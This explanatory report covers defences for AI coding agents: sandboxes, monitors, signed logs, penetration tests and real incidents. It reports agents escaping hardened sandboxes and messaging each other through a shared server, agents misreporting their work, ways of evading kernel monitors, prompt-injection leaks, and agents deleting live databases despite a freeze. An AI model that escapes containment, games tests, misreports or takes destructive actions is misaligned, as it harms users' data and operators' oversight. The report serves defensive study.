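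4. Box builds the changed files in a scratch folder. It runs Git there without the maintainer's settings, so the patch can't trigger a hook or filter on her machine.
5. Box finds the workflow file on its list of sensitive files and refuses the change unless she adds `--allow-sensitive`.
6. The signer on the host decides on each file. Box writes nothing unless the signer allows all of them.
7. Box checks that her own copy hasn't changed in the meantime, then writes each file itself, never through a linked folder that might lead elsewhere.

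If a write fails halfway, Box lists the files it has written but doesn't restore their previous versions. The user can recover those with Git if she committed her own work first.

The sensitive list covers workflows, files that change Git's behaviour, settings that affect the next run, and credential files. It leaves out the Makefile and `package.json`, both of which Docker warns about. The omission is understandable because developers change these files so often that they might start adding the flag every time. The flag applies to the whole patch, so a maintainer who adds it for a harmless edit to `.gitignore` may also let through a workflow change.

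A list can't cover `dates.py` either, although the tests will run it. Ghosh's GitHub example handles this by splitting the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in a sandbox and is the only one with a model key. The second runs the agent's code and has no secrets. The third has the token that can write to the repository and runs none of the project's code. A backdoor in the fix could not steal any secrets during the tests, but it would still run on developers' laptops and in production if someone merged it.

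### Shared skill folders

Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Docker Sandboxes can store skills on the host and share them among sandboxes, so developers don't have to install the same ones repeatedly.

The shared store also connects sandboxes that have no network route to each other. If the agent fixing the test can write to the store, an injected instruction could make it add a line to a deployment skill. Another agent may load that skill the next day and follow the line using its own credentials. Read-only access doesn't protect the second agent, because it can follow the line after only reading it. Docker therefore treats all sandboxes that share the store as one trust boundary.

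Docker's documentation gives read-only as the default in one passage and read-write in another, so users should check the setting. Existing sandboxes keep their old access until someone recreates them. A team that needs shared skills can manage them like policy files, in a repository that agents can read but not change.

### What a snapshot can undo

Deleting a disposable sandbox removes every change the agent made inside it. Restoring a snapshot undoes only the changes made since it was taken, such as those that broke the build. A snapshot helps against an attacker only if it was taken before the injection. A later snapshot restores the attacker's files, and one that includes memory also restores any hostile program that was running.

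Neither method undoes what the agent did in the outside world. If it emailed a customer, deleted a cloud database or posted a token in a public comment, someone still has to apologise to the customer, find a backup or revoke the token.

Restoring a sandbox can also cause new damage. *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run* (Fussell, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds and may wait days for a customer's answer. Agent Substrate, the Kubernetes runtime for suspended sessions, can save such an agent and resume it in under 500 milliseconds, but it doesn't track which steps the agent has completed. If the machine fails after a payment and the operator restores an earlier snapshot, the agent may pay again.

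Fussell's answer is durable execution, in which a separate system records each completed step and skips it after a restart. The machine may still fail after the bank has paid the refund but before the system has recorded the payment. To prevent a second payment, the harness can choose a unique number for the refund before the first attempt and send it with every attempt, so that the bank recognises a repeat. This works only if the bank supports such numbers. The model shouldn't choose the number, because it may choose a different one after the restart.

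### Where to keep the record

The operator can review the patch to check the work the agent returned, but needs a record to find out what else the agent did. How useful that record is depends largely on which part of the system makes it.

| Where the record is made | What it captures | What it misses | Whether a compromised agent could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Commands, processes and, if the harness runs there, the conversation | Whatever hostile code hides | Yes |
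| At an outside proxy | Connections, and full requests if it decrypts them | Work that never leaves the sandbox | No, unless it breaks into the proxy |
| In the host's kernel | Processes, files and connections of ordinary containers | Most activity inside a microVM | Only after gaining control of the host |
| At a separate signer | Each action that other parts submit | Anything they don't submit | It can't change old entries, but it can supply false details for new ones |
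| On separate hardware | Traffic with the model, and the sandbox's memory | Harm that looks like normal work | Not from the host, by design |

Records from inside the sandbox are the most detailed and are often the best way to work out why an honest agent went wrong. They are poor evidence after an attack, because code running as root can stop the logging program or feed it false events. The agent's own account isn't reliable either. NVIDIA's September announcement (2026) mentions recent cases in which agents broke out of test environments and some misreported what they had done.

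A proxy outside the sandbox avoids that problem for network traffic, but it can't record how the agent produced a request. Tracekit Box has the same limitation. If the maintainer starts a script that runs a hundred commands inside the box, Box records one command, plus any connections the script made. Ghosh hopes to add a sensor inside the virtual machine later and compare its records with the host's. A mismatch would show that one set of records is incomplete.

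### Falco and Tetragon

Falco and Tetragon are open-source tools that monitor containers from the host's kernel. Falco compares system calls with a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. Tetragon, part of the Cilium project, attaches small programs to functions inside the kernel and can also kill a process or block an operation. In an ordinary container, either tool could record that a package's installation script started a shell, read the file that stores Git passwords and opened a connection, while an outbound proxy would record only the connection.

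Both tools depend on the shared kernel. An attacker who took over the kernel through a flaw like Copy Fail could switch them off, so operators should send the tools' events to another machine immediately. Hostile code can also flood Falco with system calls until Falco drops some of them. It can avoid a tool that watches only system calls by using io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program queue file and network operations without a separate call for each. A seccomp list can block io_uring.

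Stronger isolation makes host-based monitoring tools such as Falco less useful. When an agent runs in a microVM, these tools can detect little more than the virtual machine monitor reading a disk. gVisor also hides most system calls from the host, although it can send its own events to Falco.

Alert rules written for ordinary servers also need changing. Opening a shell or installing a package inside a web server's container is a good reason for an alert, but a coding agent routinely does both.

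### NVIDIA Sentry

Sentry runs the monitor on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors and memory. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described Sentry in September as an optional addition to OpenShell. According to an October technical post from NVIDIA (2026), the card sits on the machine's only path to the model. One part of Sentry, a gateway built on Envoy, decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against rules. Another part inspects the memory of the agent's container or microVM from the card, and NVIDIA says this inspection needs no software on the host.

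Combining the two lets Sentry check whether a request comes from an unaltered container that runs only approved software, which a proxy lacks the context to do. Even an attacker who controls the host's kernel can't edit the record on the card, as long as the card's own software has no exploitable flaw. Like any proxy that decrypts traffic, the card is also an attractive target.

Memory inspection software has to work out what programs are doing from raw memory, and it may miss brief activity. It would probably not work on confidential virtual machines like those in Airlock, because nothing outside them can read their memory.

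NVIDIA says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary (Gibson, 2026, *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*). Tracekit Box is much slower because it checks with the signer whether to pause or kill a box only every two seconds during the box's first minute, and every 15 seconds after that. Speed helps only if the monitor detects the problem, and a leak through a permitted request may look like normal work.

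It is unclear whether Sentry has shipped. NVIDIA's BlueField product page lists it but gives no shipping date. OpenShell has been open source since at least September.

### How a signed log exposes changes

A record kept outside the sandbox is safe from the agent but not from a careless or dishonest operator. Tracekit, the signing system that Box uses, makes later changes detectable in four steps:

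1. The signer computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the content changes. The calculation includes the previous record's hash, so for record 41 it is *h*₄₁ = H(*h*₄₀, record 41).
2. The signer signs each record with a private key that the agent can't reach.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. It signs that hash together with the number of records. This signed summary is called a checkpoint.
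4. Anyone with the exported file and the signer's public keys can repeat the calculations offline.

If someone changes record 40, its hash no longer matches the one used for record 41. Deleting a record from the middle also breaks the chain. Cutting off the end would leave a shorter chain that still looks valid, so Tracekit closes each run with a final record and checks that the first and last records are both in the checkpoint. Ghosh's demonstration run has 102 records in a log of 5,978. Because the hashes are combined in pairs, proving that one record belongs to that log takes at most 13 hashes.

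The weak point is the signing key, because anyone who holds it can write a false history and sign it correctly. In the simplest setup, the signer runs under the same user account as Box, so any other program in that account could forge records. All the records that Ghosh reports come from this setup. Running the signer under a separate account limits forgery to the machine's administrator and whoever controls that account. A witness on another machine can also sign each checkpoint, which exposes any later rewriting.

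A log can also mislead if records are missing. If Box can't save an important record, such as the use of a secret, it stops the job and notes how many records it lost. If the signer stops responding, Box blocks all further commands and connections. This halts every job that depends on the signer, which a team may find hard to accept on a busy day.

Even a complete and unaltered log doesn't show that the agent's work was right. The agent could make a failing test pass by deleting the line that checks the result. The log would contain the test file's path, its hash and the signer's approval, and every signature would be valid. Someone has to read the test to discover that it no longer checks anything.

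## How these defences have performed in tests and incidents

Security researchers have attacked several working agent systems, including one that did almost the same job as the agent with the failing test. Most of these systems lacked much of the stack, so the results are better evidence of what goes wrong without it than of how well it resists attack.

### Two proprietary agent products

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe authorised attacks that their IBM Research team carried out on two unnamed products in 2025.

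The first product was an assistant for resolving GitHub issues. When a repository's owner tagged an issue, agents read it along with a copy of the code and returned a fix as a comment or a pull request. The testers had the assistant's source code, which saved them time, but they think a determined attacker could have learned much the same without it.

A stranger who could only file issues was able to steer the assistant. When an issue described an error that didn't match the code, the assistant often relied on the issue, so an invented error could lead to a harmful fix. The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an attack failed, which an attacker could use to refine the attack on their own repository first.

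The developers had restricted the agent to a list of the shell commands it used most in benchmark runs. But some ordinary commands for editing text and finding files can start other programs, so the testers could run any command they wanted. They then connected from the container to their own server, and found that the container could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that used the assistant. An outbound allowlist would have blocked the connection to the testers' server, and a credential limited to one repository would have prevented access to the other copies.

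The second product let users build chat agents with a Python interpreter and tools they wrote themselves. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The testers could also bypass the model by using a debugging page that ran custom tools directly.

| Protection | Issue assistant | Agent-building platform |
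|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing connections | Did not stop a connection to the testers' server | None |
| Isolation from the surroundings | Container could reach internal storage | Little system-call filtering, and access to sensitive host resources |
| Separation between jobs | Copies of other repositories within reach | Files from one session could remain for another user |
| Limits on commands | A list that the testers got around | Almost none, by design |

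The assistant's developers had assumed that an owner who tags an issue consents to everything the agent then does. They also trusted cloud infrastructure that had previously hosted ordinary applications. The infrastructure's monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

Eykholt and colleagues advise developers to treat all code that an agent runs as untrusted. They recommend a hardened container much like the one in Anthropic's guide, with no secrets left in the image. They advise basing access to tools on the task and on who owns the data, because a role alone is too broad. They also recommend checking the agent's inputs and outputs, and logging its reasoning and tool calls. Few developers have the expertise to assemble all this, so the researchers call for hardened sandboxes that a program can start with a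 simple call. Products such as E2B now offer roughly that.

The paper covers only two products and reports neither success rates nor a second test after repairs. It does show that formal review at a software company can miss basic gaps, such as a container with no limits on outbound traffic.

### Sixteen attacks on four open-source agents

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, give a more systematic comparison. They ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw and three assistants like it:

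- **IronClaw** is a rewrite that puts security first and runs many of its tools in small sandboxes.
- **Nanobot** is a deliberately short program. The researchers turned on its optional sandbox, as its documentation recommends.
- **NemoClaw** is NVIDIA's wrapper, which runs the whole of OpenClaw inside OpenShell.

Each assistant had its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean snapshot before every test. A kernel monitor, similar in principle to Tetragon, checked whether an attack had reached its goal, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

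| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected or downloaded code (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Data of other users or skills (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The agent's own program, settings and credentials (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Successful attacks (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

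The third row covers the attacks a sandbox is meant to stop, and only 2 of 15 succeeded against the three sandboxed agents. Against the same agents, attacks on other users' or skills' data succeeded in 11 of the 13 applicable cases. A sandbox around a whole agent protects the host, but the agent's users share whatever is inside. In all four assistants, one user could obtain another user's secret. Giving each user a separate sandbox would prevent this, which is another reason for Agent Sandbox's advice to run one session per sandbox.

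NemoClaw was the only system tested that blocked requests to arbitrary web pages, so its outbound filter worked. An attacker could still alter its logs, probably because the log files were in the same sandbox as the agent. OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, failed every test. One of its audit checks recognised a risky function call only if the call's opening parts were all on one line.

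The totals can't be used as a ranking. Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. The researchers also mostly kept the recommended default settings, which a careful administrator could improve on, though most users never change them. The main model was Qwen 3.5, a mid-sized open model. When the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some needed rewording. The attempt to extract another user's secret failed with GPT-5.5 within the test's budget. All three models are now well behind the frontier.

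### What OpenAI changed after its own sandboxes failed

None of those attacks required a new flaw in the sandbox, but the strongest models can find such flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October 2026 that models attacking the company's strengthened defences had escaped from hardened virtual machines.

OpenAI ran those tests after two failures. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts how, in July, agents in a test of hacking skills got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, after OpenAI had upgraded its security, an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox, and the company paused training for a second time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) covers the upgrades and the pause.

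**Shared services are part of the boundary.** The sandboxes in the July incident had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server that did. The server had previously unknown flaws, and many jobs used the same credential for it. Agents on separate tasks also used the server to leave each other messages. OpenAI blocked the first known flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way through the same server. The company later removed the server from that environment.

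This matters for the failing test because a company that runs its own package index to shorten the allowlist has built the same kind of shared service. Agents should only be able to download from the index. Each job needs its own credential, and a separate program that no agent can reach should load new packages. If the index must contact the internet, it needs an outbound allowlist as strict as the agent's. Log collectors, caches and shared skill folders should have the same restrictions.

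**The failure of one control must not disable the others.** OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and restricts their network access at two separate layers, the sandbox and the cluster. Workloads and supporting services can't change their own network limits. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that one compromise should not be enough to give access to the internet or another internal network.

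An operator can find shared points of failure by listing, for each pair of controls, every account or flaw that could disable both. For example, anyone with administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster can remove both its network policy and its admission policy, so they are not independent layers. In July, agents gained such rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. A firewall outside the cluster, run from a different account, would stay in place if that happened.

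**An offline copy is safer than a filtered connection.** In August, OpenAI still planned to let some research jobs fetch live pages through a controlled cache. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that by October the company had gone further and moved frontier models in training to an offline environment.

With an offline copy, stolen data can't leave, even if the agent finds a permitted host that relays requests. Like a company's own package index, the copy must not fetch missing items on demand. It also goes out of date, and a page with hidden instructions is just as dangerous after copying. For the failing test, an engineer can download the project's dependencies in advance and run the job with no network. If the fix needs a new library, the job fails until someone adds it.

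**Detection has to lead to action.** OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, but the responders on duty let the test continue. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour with hindsight.

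This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. In September the agent ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*), so either the monitors were slow to detect it or staff were slow to act.

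OpenAI also disclosed a third case, which involved no escape. Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking skills, had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The practice target's invented name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. A simple check that tried to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run, and stopped the run if it succeeded, would have caught the mistake. A target name ending in `.test`, which internet standards reserve for testing, couldn't have belonged to a real site.

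### How far these incidents apply elsewhere

Before the July incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the agents ran without the filters, instructions and automatic review that its customers' agents have. The 898 tasks required the agents to break into software and included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

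In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and harness could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them, so most deployments should see far fewer attempts. But these measures don't strengthen the sandbox, and an agent under an attacker's control might try just as hard as the ones in July.

Some ordinary tasks can also be impossible for an agent to complete. The trouble at OpenAI began in May with routine training tasks that needed files the agents couldn't reach. If a harness accepts "this can't be done" as a valid answer, an agent has less reason to look for a way around its limits.

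### The arithmetic of two layers

If a sandbox and an outbound proxy each fail in 1% of runs, and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 10,000 runs (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

If half of each layer's failures have a common cause, such as a flaw in the kernel that both depend on, that cause alone defeats both layers in 0.5% of runs. The combined risk is then about 50 times higher than in the first calculation. Replacing the shared part would reduce the risk more than adding a third layer that also depends on it.

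Even 1 in 10,000 is not a small risk for a busy system. The chance of at least one failure in *n* runs, each with failure probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of *p* = 0.0001 per run and *n* = 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A company that runs 50 jobs a day reaches 10,000 runs in under seven months. To keep the chance below 1% over that many runs, it would need a failure rate of about one in a million.

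The formula also assumes that runs don't affect each other. In July they did, because agents that found a way out told others how to use it. Disposable sandboxes with no shared storage help to stop an escape method found in one run from spreading to others.

### NVIDIA's claim about the Hugging Face breach

NVIDIA has said its platform could have stopped the breach. The claim appears to be based on the platform's design rather than on a test against the same attack.

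OpenShell blocks connections to unlisted hosts, but OpenAI's sandboxes already had no direct route to the internet. The agents went through a package server they were allowed to use, and any policy that lets an agent install packages has to allow a server like that. OpenShell could have limited what the agents could send to the server if the operator had written request rules and switched them from logging to blocking. These rules might have stopped the messages between agents, but they would not help against a flaw that an attacker can trigger with a request that looks like a normal download.

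Sentry might have noticed the strange behaviour, unless the requests to the package server looked like normal work. The platform would have had a better chance if OpenAI had also restricted the package server to contacting only the public registries it copied from.

In the closest independent test, by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw blocked 4 of 5 attacks on the agent's own program, settings and credentials, but 11 of 16 attacks succeeded overall. That test predates the releases that moved OpenShell's supervisor out of the sandbox, so the current version may do better. The test also used simple, known attacks, whereas the agents in July discovered new flaws. To support its claim, NVIDIA could rebuild OpenAI's old environment, including its flawed package server, and run a comparable model in it many times with and without the platform.

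### Measurements that are missing

Podala Narasimha's reference architecture for Kubernetes is one of the most complete designs for the whole stack, but it includes no figures for attack success or overhead. An operator who can build only half of its layers can't tell from the paper which ones to choose.

The tests with numerical results cover narrower questions. Ghosh's checks of Tracekit Box were scripted, and Pirch and colleagues compared finished products that differ in many ways. Neither study removed one layer at a time while keeping the agent and attacks the same, which is the most direct way to find out what each layer contributes.

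OpenAI's incidents don't give a failure rate either, because calculating one requires the number of comparable runs that stayed contained. The 1% in the example above is invented. To measure a real rate, a team has to attack its own stack and count how often the defences fail.

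## Harm done through permitted actions

Even an accurate failure rate for the whole stack would leave out harm that occurs while every defence works. In the failing-test job, the agent has to read a stranger's issue, change code and propose the change, so an attacker who can influence those steps doesn't need to breach a defence to cause harm.

### The failing test with every layer in place

Suppose the agent runs in a microVM that can reach only the package index. The agent never sees the repository token, which covers only one repository. The gateway lets the agent open pull requests but not merge them.

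The failing test checks that a new password-reset link works. It fails because of a time-zone error that makes new links look expired. The attacker's issue describes the error correctly and suggests allowing a day's tolerance when comparing times. The agent makes that change in `dates.py`, and the test passes. Links that should expire after an hour now work for a day, which gives anyone who finds an old one much longer to take over an account. The pull request goes to the right repository, and the signed log is accurate.

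The attacker can also misuse the token within its scope. An injected instruction could make the agent file pointless pull requests up to the gateway's hourly limit, or falsely claim in a pull request's description that the security team has already approved the change.

This public project has no private code to leak. On a private project, the same agent would send the source code it read to the model service, and could also copy it to any other permitted service that stores data.

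### Choosing actions and arguments

Podala Narasimha lists harmful actions that comply with policy among the risks his design doesn't eliminate. A gateway can refuse to scale a service to zero, but whether to restart the service depends on why it is failing. In one of his scenarios, a service fails because of a database it depends on, and an agent makes the outage worse by repeatedly restarting the service. A limit on changes to each object and a circuit breaker that calls a person after repeated failures would end the loop, but they can't prevent the first wrong restart. He considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

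A rule may also permit a tool call without limiting its arguments, for example by allowing payments without specifying who should receive them. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a research system that writes narrower rules for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and trusted tool definitions and turns them into permissions, such as one payment of $100 to a named company. An ordinary program then checks every call against those permissions, and in this example would refuse a second payment. When the researchers removed the check on argument values, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model.

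In another test, the system accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised requests. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The user was entitled to supply the number, and the program had no way to check whose account it was. In the failing-test job, such a system could set the repository and branch in advance, but not the most important argument, the patch, because nobody can specify it before the agent writes it.

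### Tool descriptions and skills

An agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a description can carry injected instructions. A tool server may pass review and then change its descriptions months later. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway stores a hash of each tool's description when someone approves it, and quarantines the server if the hash changes. It also rejects tools whose names an agent could confuse with those of another server's tools. Neither check helps if the reviewer missed a malicious description, or if the server changes what a tool does without changing its description.

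Skills are harder to review because they describe how to reach a goal but leave the choice of tools to the model at run time, so the same text can lead to different actions in different tasks. A reviewer can reject an obviously hostile skill but can't predict everything an agent will do with a harmless-looking one. Marketplaces offer over a million skills for assistants like OpenClaw, according to Pirch and colleagues, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. The sandbox, allowlist and token scope still limit what a malicious skill can do, as they do for any other injection.

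### Memory and messages between agents

Some agents save notes for later sessions. If the agent saves the attacker's suggestion as a note, such as "this project allows a day's tolerance in date checks", the note remains after the sandbox is deleted and may influence later fixes. Podala Narasimha recommends recording which user, tool and session each note came from, reviewing notes based on untrusted text before saving them, and keeping earlier versions of the memory. An operator who discovers a hostile issue can then remove everything derived from it, although the records of origin don't establish whether a note is true.

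*ToolFence* treats a remembered approval as ordinary data, so permission given in one task can't authorise an action in another. Memory poisoning was among the easier attacks to stop in its tests, where every defence kept the success rate below 5% on Qwen3-max, a large Chinese model, and below 10% on Llama. But the tests counted unauthorised actions, so a false note in memory that only made a fix worse would not count as a successful attack.

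Messages between agents have a similar weakness. If each agent has to prove its identity to the gateway, a hostile program can't pose as a trusted agent. But a genuine agent may pass on text from an attacker, and the agent receiving it will usually treat it as its user's instructions.

### Leaks through permitted services

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an assistant for everyday office work. By default, it could connect to only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own API. Two days later, PromptArmor demonstrated in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that an injected instruction could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the attack supplied the attacker's API key, so all the traffic went to a permitted address. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude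 Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine.

A proxy that replaces any key the agent supplies with the company's own, as OpenShell's model router does, would have stopped this leak. Every other permitted service with user accounts needs a similar rule. Email is even harder to secure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a prompt-injected agent can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

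The GitLost attack also used only permitted connections. SiliconANGLE's *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) credits its discovery to Noma Labs, which disclosed it in July. Levi reports that the attacker needed no login to the victim's systems and that the private material appeared in a public comment. No allowlist could have prevented the leak, because the agent needed access to GitHub to do its job. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented it by keeping the agent from reading private material.

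The allowlist has to include the model provider, which receives everything in the agent's context. Tools can remove keys and personal details before returning results, but a coding agent has to see the code. A company depends on its contract with the provider to protect the data that is still sent. The company could instead run an open model on its own machines, which keeps the data in-house but adds another server to secure.

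### Deletions with valid credentials

No attacker was involved in the best-known cases of agents destroying data. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. A freeze on changes to live systems was in place, but it evidently relied on the agent to obey it, since nothing blocked the command. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

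The blogger alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes a worse case from 26 February 2026. The author, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code and Terraform to set up a new website alongside an existing course platform:

1. He had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no existing resources and started creating duplicates.
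2. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old state file over so that the agent could compare the two sets. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file.
4. The agent announced that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting resources one by one. The state file now listed the live platform, so Terraform deleted its network, its servers and a database holding 2.5 years of students' work.

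The automatic snapshots disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month.

On 24 April, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it misused a token with full access. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the call that deleted the database also deleted the backups stored with it, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

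A sandbox would not have prevented the Terraform or PocketOS deletions. The agents needed to reach the cloud provider, and credential injection would have added the real key to the delete requests. Narrower permissions would have prevented both deletions. PocketOS could have used a staging-only token, and Grigorev could have used a role that couldn't delete databases.

### One author's coverage matrix

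Podala Narasimha rates how well each layer of his Kubernetes design covers ten threats. The ratings are his own assessment of that design, not measurements. In condensed form:

| Threat | Main controls | Supporting layers |
|---|---|---|
| Injection that changes the agent's goal | Permissions and admission rules, gateway, data handling, approvals and budgets | 3 |
| Harmful use of a permitted tool | Permissions and admission rules, gateway, approvals and budgets | 1 |
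| Confused deputy | Identity, permissions and admission rules | 2 |
| Malicious or altered tools | Gateway | 5 |
| Hostile code and escape | Isolation, runtime monitoring | 2 |
| Theft of data or credentials | Network rules, data handling | 3 |
| Poisoned memory | Data handling | 4 |
| Runaway actions | Gateway, runtime monitoring, approvals and budgets | 1 |
| Impersonation between agents | Gateway | 1 |
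| Actions nobody can trace | Identity, gateway, approvals and budgets | 1 |

Much of the effort in most sandbox products goes into isolation, which is a main control for only one threat, while the gateway is a main control for six. Three threats have only one main control each, and they reach the agent through tool descriptions, its own notes and other agents' messages, all of which it tends to trust.

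The controls in the second row offer less protection than they appear to. They can refuse arguments that someone knew in advance to be harmful, but of these controls, only a careful human review would catch the one-day tolerance in `dates.py`.

### Human approval

Requiring a person's approval makes sense for a command like `terraform destroy`. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway holds the call and shows the approver the requester's identity, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. The approval covers only that call and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

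The approver still has to notice the problem. Grigorev saw the agent announce the destroy command and let it continue because the explanation sounded logical. Frequent approval prompts make problems harder to notice, as Anthropic found with its own users.

This approval fatigue is understandable, because few people stay alert when almost every request is harmless. Suppose someone receives 100 requests each working day and one a month is harmful. That is about 1 in 2,000, so a person who approves everything without reading is right 99.95% of the time.

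Asking for approval less often helps. Podala Narasimha lets agents read data and open pull requests without approval, requires approval for direct changes to live systems, and forbids deletion there. For the failing test, an approval prompt would add almost nothing, because the maintainer wanted the agent to open a pull request in `widgets`.

### Removing one of the three risky properties

Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised session at most two of the three properties. The failing-test job can meet the rule if the agent reads the issue and writes the patch without a token or any outgoing connections except downloads, and a program outside the sandbox submits the patch.

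Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach probably gives the most protection against theft for the effort, because an injected agent then has nothing secret to steal and nobody has to spot the injection. But the agent's patch still contains the attacker's suggestion, and someone with more permissions may merge it.

The rule protects much less against mistakes. As far as the published accounts show, the agents in the three deletion cases had read no hostile content. They could access sensitive resources and make changes, a combination the rule permits.

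### Changes only through reviewed pull requests

If every change has to go through a pull request, a second person sees it before it takes effect, and the team can reverse it later. This would have helped Grigorev, because a reviewer would have seen the plan to destroy a live database. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

Code is harder to judge than a list of deletions. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker, of the code-review company CodeRabbit, describes AI-written code that might have passed a quick review but would have crashed the company's live database. His employer sells a remedy for this problem, but his example is believable. Nolan also cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions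 that a prominent coding test had marked as passing. Newer models may do better, but a passing test isn't enough for a reviewer to rely on.

The reviewer should ask whether the password-reset fix repairs the failure and also what it newly permits. A second test, checking that a two-hour-old link fails, would have exposed the problem. Someone who hasn't relied on the attacker's issue should write that test.

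### Deletion protection and backups

After his loss, Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's settings. He notes that anyone with the right permissions can still turn it off with a command. The agent's account therefore shouldn't have those permissions, or the protection will only slow down an agent that keeps trying to finish its task.

He also moved some backups out of Terraform's control. Both he and PocketOS lost backups along with their databases, so at least one copy should be in an account that the agent's credentials can't reach. Each night, his system now builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it to check that the backup works.

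Backups may also be incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups saved only part of the data. Even when backups work as planned, a company that makes one a night can lose a day's work, and no backup can undo a leak.

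### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, aims to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. A privileged model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and returns values to that program but can't call tools, so an injected instruction can change a value but can't add a step. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and checks this record against security policies before every tool call.

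*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. The researchers gave three agents CaMeL without extra policies and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hidden instruction in the database told the system to email the data to an outsider as well. The first two agents handled the text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the request as its user's instructions and emailed the data to the outsider.

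The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request into instructions, which can't include anything derived from a tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees.

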